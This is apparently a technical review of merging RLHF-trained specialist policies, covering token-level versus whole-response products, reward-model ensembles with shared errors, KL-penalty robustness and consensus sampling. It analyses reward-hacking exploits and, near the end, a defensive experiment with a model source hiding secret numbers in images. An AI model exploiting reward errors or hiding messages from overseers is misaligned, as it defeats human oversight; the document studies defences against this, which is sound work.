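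Kurennoy and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. To make it concrete, suppose the first token determines whether an answer stays neutral in a dispute or takes a side. The second token picks one of two wordings for a neutral answer, or one of the two sides. Each specialist takes a side with probability 5/8. Both choose between the neutral wordings at random, but when they take a side, one picks the first side 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time.

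| Policy | Neutral, wording 1 | Neutral, wording 2 | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 18.75% | 18.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| Second specialist | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| Whole-response product | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Local product | 18.75% | 18.75% | 31.25% | 31.25% |

The geometric mean of 56.25% and 6.25% is 18.75%, so all four responses are equally likely under the whole-response product, and half of its answers take a side. The local product takes a side 62.5% of the time. The specialists agree on that probability for the first token, and the decoder chooses the first token before their disagreement about the second can affect it.

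These specialists are exactly optimal for a simple pair of rewards. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the first reward is about 1.1 for side 1, −1.1 for side 2 and 0 for a neutral answer, and the second reward swaps the two sides. The mean reward is 0 for every response, so a policy trained on it stays at the reference policy and takes a side half the time. Each specialist takes a side more often than that because it can pick the side its own reward favours. The local product also takes a side more often, but it picks each side with equal probability, so it gains no reward on average.

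The closed form for the trained policy shows that this happens generally. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that continue from a token gives

$$\pi_i(v \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_i/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the reference policy's completions after $v$. The local product therefore weights a token by $\prod_i \mathbb{E}[e^{r_i/\beta}]^{w_i}$, while the policy for the mean reward weights it by $\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}\big]$. Hölder's inequality says that the first quantity is never smaller than the second. In the example, they are 5/3 and 1 after the token that takes a side, and both are 1 after the neutral token. The local product overrates openings that different specialists would finish in different ways.

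Combining models token by token can weaken the product's protection against reward exploits. In the previous section's example, the product gave the sound response, A, 23% of the time and the two exploits, B and C, the rest of the time. Suppose B and C begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. Each specialist opens with A's token 11% of the time, so the local product also gives A 11% of the time, no more than the mixture does. If all three responses began with different tokens, the local product would give A the full 23%.

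### Weighting each response by the disagreement along it

A decoder can record how far it has strayed from the whole-response product. Multiplying the local rule along a response $y$, with $h_t$ standing for the text before token $t$, gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} = \prod_t q(y_t \mid h_t)\, z(h_t) = q(y)\,\rho(y), \qquad \rho(y) = \prod_t z(h_t).$$

The whole-response product is therefore $q(y)\rho(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $\rho$ over the local decoder's responses. In the two-token example, $\rho$ is 1 for neutral answers and $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$ for answers that take a side, so $Z = 3/8 + 5/8 \times 0.6 = 0.75$. The corrected probability of taking a side is $5/8 \times 0.6 / 0.75 = 1/2$.

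The weight $\rho$ also measures disagreement. The previous section showed that the product's average KL divergence from the specialists is minus the logarithm of its total before normalisation. Applying that to each token and adding up gives

$$-\log \rho(y) = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_t)\big).$$

A token adds nothing to the sum if the specialists agree on it, and adds 0.51 if one specialist splits 90/10 between two options and the other splits 10/90. No token can reduce the sum. The local decoder produces responses with a high sum too often and responses with a low sum too rarely. If every response had the same sum, the two products would match, however much the specialists disagreed.

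Before drawing each token, an exact decoder would correct its probability by multiplying the token's geometric mean by the specialists' product summed over every possible continuation. That sum is 1 or 0.6 in the example, but for a real response it has far too many terms to compute.

### Accepting or rejecting complete responses

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a cheaper correction, which Gareev and colleagues had applied to language models in 2024. The decoder generates $M$ complete responses independently and records $\rho$ for each. It starts by holding the first response. For each later response $y'$, it replaces the held response $y$ with probability

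$$\min\{1,\; \rho(y')/\rho(y)\},$$

and it returns the response it holds at the end. The unknown constant $Z$ cancels in the ratio, and the procedure needs no reward model.

In the example, accepting or rejecting with two candidates reduces the probability of taking a side from 62.5% to 53.1%, and each further candidate removes three quarters of the remaining error. A common alternative draws one response from the pool with probability proportional to $\rho$, which gives 56.6% with two candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that accepting or rejecting is at least as accurate as this alternative for any number of candidates, under a broad family of distance measures that includes KL divergence. Always returning the candidate with the highest $\rho$ lowers the probability too far, to 39.1% with two candidates and about 1.5% with nine.

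The correction can only return a response that the local decoder has generated, which makes long responses difficult. Kurennoy and colleagues consider a response made of $N$ independent copies of the two-token example. The whole-response product takes a side in about half of the copies, while the local decoder does so in about five eighths. As $N$ grows, the decoder almost never generates a response that takes a side in only half of them. The number of candidates needed grows roughly as $e^{0.032N}$, which is about 25 for a response of 200 tokens and 10 million for one of 1,000. For very long responses, even that many candidates fail to cover about half of the target's probability. No rule for choosing among them can do better, even with full knowledge of both distributions.

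Their calculations on small artificial problems show the same trend at short lengths. With three random policies and a four-token vocabulary, adding a second candidate reduced the average KL divergence from the target by 94% for three-token responses, 86% for six tokens and 78% for ten.

Real responses may not contain a new, independent disagreement every two tokens, so these numbers don't predict the results for a particular pair of specialists. The bias is small when the specialists stay close to a common policy. For a fixed response length, halving their separation cuts the KL divergence of the local product from the target about sixteenfold. Exact sampling doesn't always take exponentially many evaluations, either. In the repeated example, a decoder that looks one token ahead can correct each choice exactly, with computation that grows only in proportion to length. Language models can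 look ahead using a learned estimate of the continuations' value, but a poor estimate can make the candidates worse than those from the plain local product.

### Tests on mathematics and chat

Kurennoy and colleagues tested the correction with Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small open model from Google. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they trained one specialist for accuracy and one for brevity. For HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preference labels, they trained one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained all four specialists as adapters on the same base model, using direct preference optimisation. Two reward models built on GPT-2-large labelled the HH-RLHF training pairs and also scored the final responses, so the scores are a better measure of success at the training objective than of quality as people would judge it.

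Each test used 1,319 held-out prompts and three weightings, with eight pools of 17 responses for each prompt and weighting. The table shows the change from a single local-product response to the corrected choice from a pool of 17. Reward changes are in the reward models' own units.

| Weight on accuracy or helpfulness | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted HH-RLHF reward |
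|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.2 points | −16 tokens | −0.077 | +0.042 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 | +1.3 points | −28 tokens | −0.112 | +0.090 | −0.011 |
| 0.75 | +1.1 points | −42 tokens | −0.114 | +0.067 | −0.069 |

On GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy and shortened responses. Accuracy with the local product was between 88.5% and 89.2%, and average length was between 260 and 330 tokens. Three candidates achieved most of the improvement, raising accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points and shortening responses by 11 to 26 tokens. Part of the shortening probably comes from the weight itself, since a longer response gives the specialists more chances to disagree.

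Choosing the most common answer among the same 17 responses raised accuracy by another 1.2 to 1.6 points over the correction, though the chosen responses were 12 to 36 tokens longer. Accuracy did not clearly differ between accepting or rejecting and drawing in proportion to $\rho$. Using three candidates tripled the number of generated tokens, but the average wait rose by only 16–20% because one GPU generated them in parallel.

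Nobody can calculate the corrected output probabilities for full responses, so Kurennoy and colleagues use the spread of $\rho$ within each pool to put a lower bound on the improvement. At equal weights on GSM8K, the correction brought the output at least 1.64 nats (units based on natural logarithms) closer to the whole-response product in KL divergence, so the local product must have been at least that far away before the correction. A separate test was limited to four tokens from the middle of an answer and the eight most likely tokens at each step. The average divergence there was about 0.0013 nats. A bias that looks negligible over a few tokens can therefore become large over a full answer.

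On HH-RLHF the guaranteed improvement was smaller, between 0.06 and 0.28 nats. These bounds do not measure how much error remains. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that one cannot in general use sampled responses and their weights to show that the remaining error is small, because a response that never appeared in the pool may have much of the probability under the target.

On HH-RLHF, moving closer to the product lowered the weighted reward at two of the three weightings, and the small rise at the third was within the margin of error. The correction favours responses on which the specialists agree. Here those responses were more harmless but less helpful, and at the two higher weights on helpfulness, the loss in helpfulness outweighed the gain in harmlessness.

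This doesn't contradict the theory. Even with perfect specialists, the product's objective includes the KL penalty, so a better sample from the product can have a lower reward. In the two-token example, the mean reward is zero throughout, and the correction helps only by reducing the penalty.

Imperfect specialists are a more serious problem. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which the actual specialists disagree least on the branch where ideal specialists would disagree most. The correction moves probability towards that branch, so each extra candidate moves the output closer to the product of the actual specialists and further from the policy for the mean reward. The HH-RLHF scores alone can't show how much of the fall comes from imperfect training and how much from the penalty.

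### The same problem in sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made up of several subagents, each with its own reward. Each subagent estimates the total future reward after every available action, called the action's Q-value. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the result is globally optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but suboptimal if they use Q-learning.

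Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Q-learning and Sarsa differ when an arbitrator chooses among the actions that subagents prefer. Q-learning values an action as if the subagent's own best policy will choose everything afterwards, even though the arbitrator will. Sarsa learns from the actions that the whole agent takes. A language specialist trained alone resembles the Q-learning subagent, because its probability for the next token reflects how well it would do if it also wrote the rest of the response.

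Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show why the sum is too high. Suppose that an action $a$ earns a combined reward $r$ and leads to a new state $x'$, and that future rewards count at a discount γ per step. Adding the separately learned values gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j \max_{a'} Q_j(x', a')\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} \sum_j w_j Q_j(x', a')\Big].$$

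On the left side, each subagent chooses the next action that is best for it, while on the right they must all choose the same one. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for all of them, so the gap is largest where they disagree most.

Summing subagents' values can make an agent wait forever instead of collecting a reward. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can collect one of two rewards, which ends the task, or stay put and earn nothing. Let both rewards be 1 and γ be 0.9. Collecting either reward has a summed value of 1. Staying put has a higher summed value, 1.8, because each subagent's value is computed as if the agent will collect that subagent's reward at the next step.

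One remedy is to have every subagent evaluate the joint policy instead of its own. If all the subagents see the full state, their learning updates sum exactly to the update of a single learner trained on the combined reward. This removes the overestimate, but it also gives up the main advantage of separate specialists, because the joint policy depends on the weighting and a new weighting would require more training.

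Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, keep the specialists separate and learn the size of the overestimate. Their agents earn a bonus for randomness, with weight α, which works like a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. For two specialists with weights $b$ and $1-b$, the correct value of an action is

$$Q^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - C(s,a),$$

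$$C(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \int \pi_1(a' \mid s')^{b}\, \pi_2(a' \mid s')^{1-b}\, e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha}\, da'\Big].$$

Without the last factor, the integral would be the normaliser $z$ for the next action, and minus its logarithm would be the specialists' disagreement at that step. The last factor accounts for disagreement at later steps, so $C$ is a penalty for the conflict that an action leads to. Kurennoy and colleagues note that the local product for language models omits this same correction, in its form for responses of limited length. In the two-token example with β = 1, the penalty for taking a side is 0.51.

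Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on tasks where the best compromise is away from the places either specialist goes. In one task, a point moves around a square with three target areas. The first area gives 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, a neighbouring area gives the reverse, and a third area elsewhere gives 0.75 on both. With equal weights, the first two areas are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 0.75. Both specialists head for the same part of the square to reach their own targets, so multiplying their action probabilities sends the point there too. The corrected policy went to the third area.

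Urain, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, also control robots by multiplying policies at each step, because searching over whole trajectories takes much more computation. Multiplying the policies gives a movement that suits every objective at the current step, such as approaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. Later conflicts between the policies affect that movement only if something like $C$ accounts for them.

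A policy trained on the combined reward needs no such correction in principle. It is trained on scores for complete responses that it wrote itself, so the value of an opening already depends on how the policy will continue. In the two-token example it would take a side half the time, and in the point task it would head for the shared area.

Hunt and colleagues included a learner of this kind, which estimated action values for the combined reward at every weighting. It found the shared area in the point task, but it failed to learn a good policy for a simulated four-legged robot, where the corrected specialists succeeded. However, the correction requires learning $C$ for each pair of specialists and across weightings, and $C$ becomes much harder to estimate when more than two specialists are combined.

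## Errors that reward models share

Averaging reward models, or multiplying the specialists trained on them, helps when the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, each reward model had a flaw that the other lacked. But reward models often learn from the same annotators and start from similar networks, so they may all overrate the same response. No rule that uses only their scores, or only the policies trained on those scores, can reliably correct such an error.

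### How many members an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each reward model's score into three parts:

$$r_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_i(x) + e_i(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $b_i$ is an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt, and $e_i$ is an error that varies from response to response. The offsets don't affect which response has the highest mean score, so only the errors $e_i$ can cause a search to pick a worse response.

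Suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance σ² over the candidate responses, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The sum of $k$ errors has $k$ variances of σ² and $k(k-1)$ covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right).$$

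Independent members would give σ²/k, so the ensemble is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent members. Five members with an error correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than 2, because the limit is 1/ρ. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would make the original five count as 2.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

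### Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ

A natural way to look for errors is to measure how far the members' scores spread around their mean. If the members have the same offsets, the expected variance of the scores for a response is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho).$$

Adding this disagreement to the variance of the mean error gives exactly σ², so each part of the error variance either remains after averaging or appears as disagreement. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains and the other 40% appears as disagreement. If the correlation is 1, the members agree perfectly and averaging removes nothing. Low disagreement can mean that the members are accurate or that they are all wrong in the same way.

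Suppose five reward models all score a padded answer 5 and a concise one 3. The padded answer may be better by 2, or the two may be equally good and all five models may overrate padding by 2. The scores, and any statistic computed from them, are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example by showing that adding any function of the response to the true quality $q$ and subtracting it from every error $e_i$ leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting shared error therefore requires either outside evidence, such as human ratings or tests that a program must pass, or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

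Outside evidence has errors too. If a developer measures every reward model against the same noisy quality rating, the rating's noise enters every estimated error and is indistinguishable from an error the models share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but using a rating with noise of variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.63. They corrected this by measuring the errors separately against two ratings with independent noise and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors, which gave 0.62.

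Independent ratings may be hard to find where answers can't be checked. When Afrin and Shihab used ratings from two reward models of different families, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### How much quality a search can lose

Best-of-n returns the response with the highest mean score. Call the selected response $s$, the truly best candidate $b$, and their mean errors $z_s$ and $z_b$. Since $s$ won, $q_s + z_s \ge q_b + z_b$, and so

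$$q_b - q_s \;\le\; z_s - z_b.$$

The loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest mean errors among the $n$ candidates. To bound that gap, Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. They then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[q_b - q_s] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2v\log n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean error if the errors are normal, and a similar measure of spread otherwise. The candidates don't have to be independent.

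The bound grows slowly with $n$. Going from 32 candidates to 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues used, raises it by 65%. Adding reward models doesn't lower it much when their errors are correlated. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 32 candidates, the bound is 5.3 for one reward model, 4.1 for five and 3.7 for an unlimited number. If the errors were independent, five reward models would lower it to 2.4.

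These figures are worst cases. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. Although the bound grows with $n$, the expected quality of the selected response also keeps rising if quality and the mean error are independent normal variables. The gain in quality is then a constant fraction of the gain from perfect selection. When quality also has variance 1 and ρ = 0.5, that fraction is 71% for one reward model, 79% for five and 82% for an unlimited number. Quality can fall only if the errors have heavier tails or depend on quality, as they would if padding raised scores and made responses worse.

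The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors still satisfy the same tail condition given everything seen so far. Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their guarantee covers policy training, which can break this condition by moving the policy towards the responses that the reward models overrate most.

### Tests on real reward models

In one test, Afrin and Shihab compared a single reward model with a panel of four reward models from three model families. The single model and the panel each selected one of 32 responses written by a small language model, and the scores of a separate reward model were used as a proxy for true quality.

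| Generator | Reward models | Effective number | Overstatement of the selected response | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The larger panel cut overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The effective numbers are probably too low, because noise in the single quality rating makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having more members from the effect of which models were added.

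A second test avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab tested every possible subset of five reward models on the same school mathematics problems and measured quality by whether the final answer was correct. Of 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. Choosing candidates by the mean of all five scores gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Choosing by the minimum, by the mean with a penalty for disagreement, or by a weighted mean designed to reduce error variance gave 13 each. Using only the reward model that had done best on separate problems gave 9. None of these alternatives clearly differed from the plain mean. Compared with the average single reward model, the mean of all five gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

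This is a weak test of the rules, because the generator was right only 3% of the time and most of the rules' results differed by one problem. Even here, where answers are easy to check, the researchers couldn't turn their measurements into a useful guarantee. They had data from 80 problems for estimating the error variance, but calculated that they would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

### Caution when data are thin

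Reward models can also share an error because they learned from the same sparse data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is infinitely high, and a policy trained on the scores will choose it. Five reward models fitted to this dataset would all learn from the same unlucky comparison, so they could all overrate the third response.

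The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging each response by the lowest reward that the data plausibly allow. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the estimated reward and $m(y)$ a margin wide enough that the true reward lies within $\hat r(y) \pm m(y)$ for every response. Choose the response $\hat y$ with the highest lower bound $\hat r - m$, and let $y^*$ be the best response. Then

$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - m(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y^*) - m(y^*) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - 2m(y^*).$$

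Choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound limits the loss to twice the margin for the best response, $2m(y^*)$, however little the data cover the others. Choosing the response $\hat y$ with the highest estimate gives a bound of $m(y^*) + m(\hat y)$, and $\hat y$ may hardly appear in the data. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the loss from using a lower confidence bound comes only from underestimating the best policy.

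Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version for preference data. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With $N$ comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. They also construct a case with four responses where choosing the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Because comparisons don't determine the offset of the scores, they measure each margin relative to a reference point, and suggest using the features that appear most often in the data as that point.

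In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) measure how well the data cover a policy with a coefficient. When the data come from the reference policy, this coefficient is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses. A policy that always gives a response that the reference gives 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100. Pessimistic methods need an amount of data that grows with the coefficient of the best policy, while methods without pessimism typically need enough data for the worst-covered policy they might choose.

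Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes an earlier result that choosing the highest estimate does as well as choosing pessimistically in the worst case over all problems with a finite list of options. A pessimistic rule has an advantage when the data cover the best option well. If the best option is rare in the data, the rule is likely to reject it.

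The lower confidence bound of a reward ensemble is not guaranteed to fall below the true reward, because its penalty measures only how much the models disagree. If five reward models overrate a padded response by an average of 2 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation still leaves the score 1.9 points too high. Even a proper statistical margin accounts only for error from limited data. If annotators favour padding, collecting more comparisons narrows the margin around the wrong value.

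The guarantee also requires bounded rewards, since no finite margin can correct an infinite estimate. Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation with unbounded rewards and 60 comparisons. The pessimistic estimate still led to over-optimisation, although they used only one random seed.

### How the KL penalty protects against reward errors

The KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it gives some protection against errors they share. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a policy trained with a penalty of this general kind is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an imagined adversary who is penalized for changing the original reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes to the reward the KL penalty protects against.

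Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response, so the true reward is $r - \Delta$. The earlier formula for the training objective shows that no policy can push the objective for a reward above $\beta \log Z$. Applying this to Δ as if it were the reward, and rearranging, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

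Brekelmans and colleagues consider errors for which $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}] \le 1$. Under these errors, the policy's true reward is at least the objective value it reached in training. The most damaging error in this set is $\Delta = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability training raised the most. For larger errors, the guarantee weakens by the last term of the inequality.

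Suppose every reward model overrates one type of flawed response by 3 and scores everything else correctly. If the reference policy gives such responses 0.1% of the time, the last term is only 0.02 at β = 1 but 2.3 at β = 0.1. If it gives them 30% of the time, the term is 1.9 even at β = 1. The KL penalty therefore protects well against rare exploits when β is large, but poorly against common faults like padding.

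The inequality doesn't guarantee an improvement on the reference policy either. In the A, B, C example, suppose the sound response is worth 1 and both exploits are worth 0. The policy trained on the mean reward then has an expected quality of 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the untrained reference. The inequality guarantees only 0.16.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, because it grows only with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Making a response 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9β to the penalty each time the policy gives it. They use a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself, and prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy being matched.

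The KL penalty looks better if staying near the reference policy is part of the goal, not just a safeguard. The ideal policy then never makes a response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, so data from the reference policy always cover it to some extent. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes earlier results for this case, in which plain estimates can work without pessimism but may need data that grow exponentially in 1/β, while lower confidence bounds need only polynomial growth. Liu proves that plain estimates can fail at small β when the data contain many rarely seen actions, while a pessimistic method succeeds.

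The inequality gives no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is then infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference and becoming no more useful. Suppose one in a million of the reference's responses has a score of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. If even rarer responses have even larger errors, a policy can raise its average score by the same amount at a smaller divergence.

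Kwa and colleagues prove that quality rises without limit as β approaches zero if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the proof also requires them to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are not.

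### Specialists inherit the shared error

Policies trained on flawed scores reproduce the flaws. We can add a fourth response, D, to the A, B, C example. D is padded and worthless, but both reward models give it a score of 3. The reference policy now produces each response 25% of the time, and β is still 1.

| Policy | A (sound) | B (exploits first model) | C (exploits second model) | D (exploits both) |
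|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 6% | 46% | 2% | 46% |
| Second specialist | 6% | 2% | 46% | 46% |
| Mixture | 6% | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| Product, or training on the mean reward | 9% | 14% | 14% | 63% |
| Minimum, or training on the minimum reward | 11% | 4% | 4% | 81% |

Rules that suppress disagreement more strictly produce D more often. Normalisation divides the probability taken from B and C between A and D in proportion to what they already had, so D stays 7.4 times as likely as A under every rule. Caution still helps here because the sound response, A, becomes more common, but most of the freed probability goes to the shared exploit, D.

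Afrin and Shihab's argument about scores extends to policies. Suppose D is excellent in one world and worthless in another, but the reward models are identical in both. Training then produces the same specialists, so any merging rule, including weight averaging and distillation, produces the same policy in both worlds. A rule that suppresses D when it is worthless would also suppress it when it is excellent. To tell these worlds apart, a developer needs evidence that didn't come from the flawed reward models, such as a direct check of D or a specialist trained on a reward without the flaw.

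## Taking the minimum across models

One specialist without the shared flaw can protect the group, even if nobody knows which specialist it is. If that specialist almost never gives a bad response, the minimum of the policies assigns that response a low probability too. Normalising can undo this protection because it scales up the remaining probability. Consensus sampling, the procedure by Kalai and colleagues, limits the scaling by sometimes giving no answer.

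### The algorithm and its guarantee

The developer has $k$ policies and chooses two numbers: $s$, how many of the policies they assume are safe, and $R$, how many attempts to allow. Each attempt draws a response $y$ from a randomly chosen policy. Writing $\pi_{(i)}(y)$ for the $i$-th lowest of the $k$ policies' probabilities for $y$, the procedure returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \pi_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(y)}.$$

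After $R$ rejections it abstains.

The denominator is the chance of drawing $y$, so it cancels, and a single attempt returns $y$ with probability equal to the numerator, the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities. Summing this over all responses gives $Z$, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$.

In the A, B, C example, the two specialists have probabilities (0.114, 0.844, 0.042) and (0.114, 0.042, 0.844). With $s = 1$, the procedure always accepts the sound response, A, because both specialists assign it the same probability. It accepts each exploit 0.042/0.443, or 9.5%, of the time. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.114 + 0.042 + 0.042 = 0.198.

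| Attempts allowed | A (sound) | B (exploit) | C (exploit) | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 4% | 4% | 80% |
| 5 | 38% | 14% | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 57% | 21% | 21% | 1% |

Raising $R$ gives more answers, but 58% of them are sound whatever $R$ is, the same share as under the normalised minimum.

The main theorem covers any set $U$ of unsafe responses. The chance that the procedure returns something in $U$ is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest policies, where a policy's risk is its own chance of giving a response in $U$. This holds because the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities the policies assign to a response can't exceed the mean over any particular $s$ policies, including the safest ones, and $R$ attempts multiply the risk by at most $R$. The developer doesn't have to define $U$ or identify the safe policies.

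In the example, the second specialist gives exploit B 4.2% of the time, so the theorem limits B to 21% at $R = 5$. B's actual rate is 14%. The bound is only useful if a single specialist is safe against everything in $U$. If $U$ contains both exploits, each specialist has a risk of 89%, so the bound exceeds 100%.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less without giving a worse guarantee for the worst-case choice of $s$ safe policies. The multiplier on risk never exceeds $1/Z$, however large $R$ is, so in the example it stays below about 5.1.

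The motivating case for consensus sampling is a model that hides secret messages in ordinary-looking output, where inspecting the output may not reveal them. The experiment used three sources built from the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two generated images normally, and the third hid a 67-bit number in every image. Over 30 prompts with $s = 2$, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. This was an easy test because the two normal sources were the same model with the same settings, so their output distributions overlapped perfectly.

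### When the policies don't overlap

The bound on risk holds even if the policies have no responses in common, but in that case the procedure always abstains. The overlap of a set of policies is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability that any of them gives the response. If the $s$ safe policies are a majority and have overlap Δ, the chance of abstaining is at most $(1-\Delta/s)^R$. With three policies, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this bound is $0.9^R$, which is 35% at $R = 10$ and 4% at $R = 30$. But at $R = 30$ the risk can be 30 times that of the safe policies, so the developer needs policies that are very safe to begin with.

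If most of the policies are unsafe, the method can't guarantee both safety and answers. If the developer sets $s$ to the true number of safe policies, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe policies can force abstention by never giving the safe policies' responses. Setting $s$ too high is worse. Suppose two of three policies always give the same harmful response, the third never gives it, and the developer sets $s = 2$. Each attempt returns the harmful response with probability 1/2 and never returns anything else, so the user receives it within five attempts 97% of the time.

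Harmless differences in wording also reduce overlap. Suppose two policies give equally good answers, but whenever two phrasings are equivalent, one picks the first 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% after one such choice, 53% after ten independent choices and 4% after a hundred. With $s = 1$ and $R = 5$, the chance of abstaining rises from almost nothing to 2% and then to 80%.

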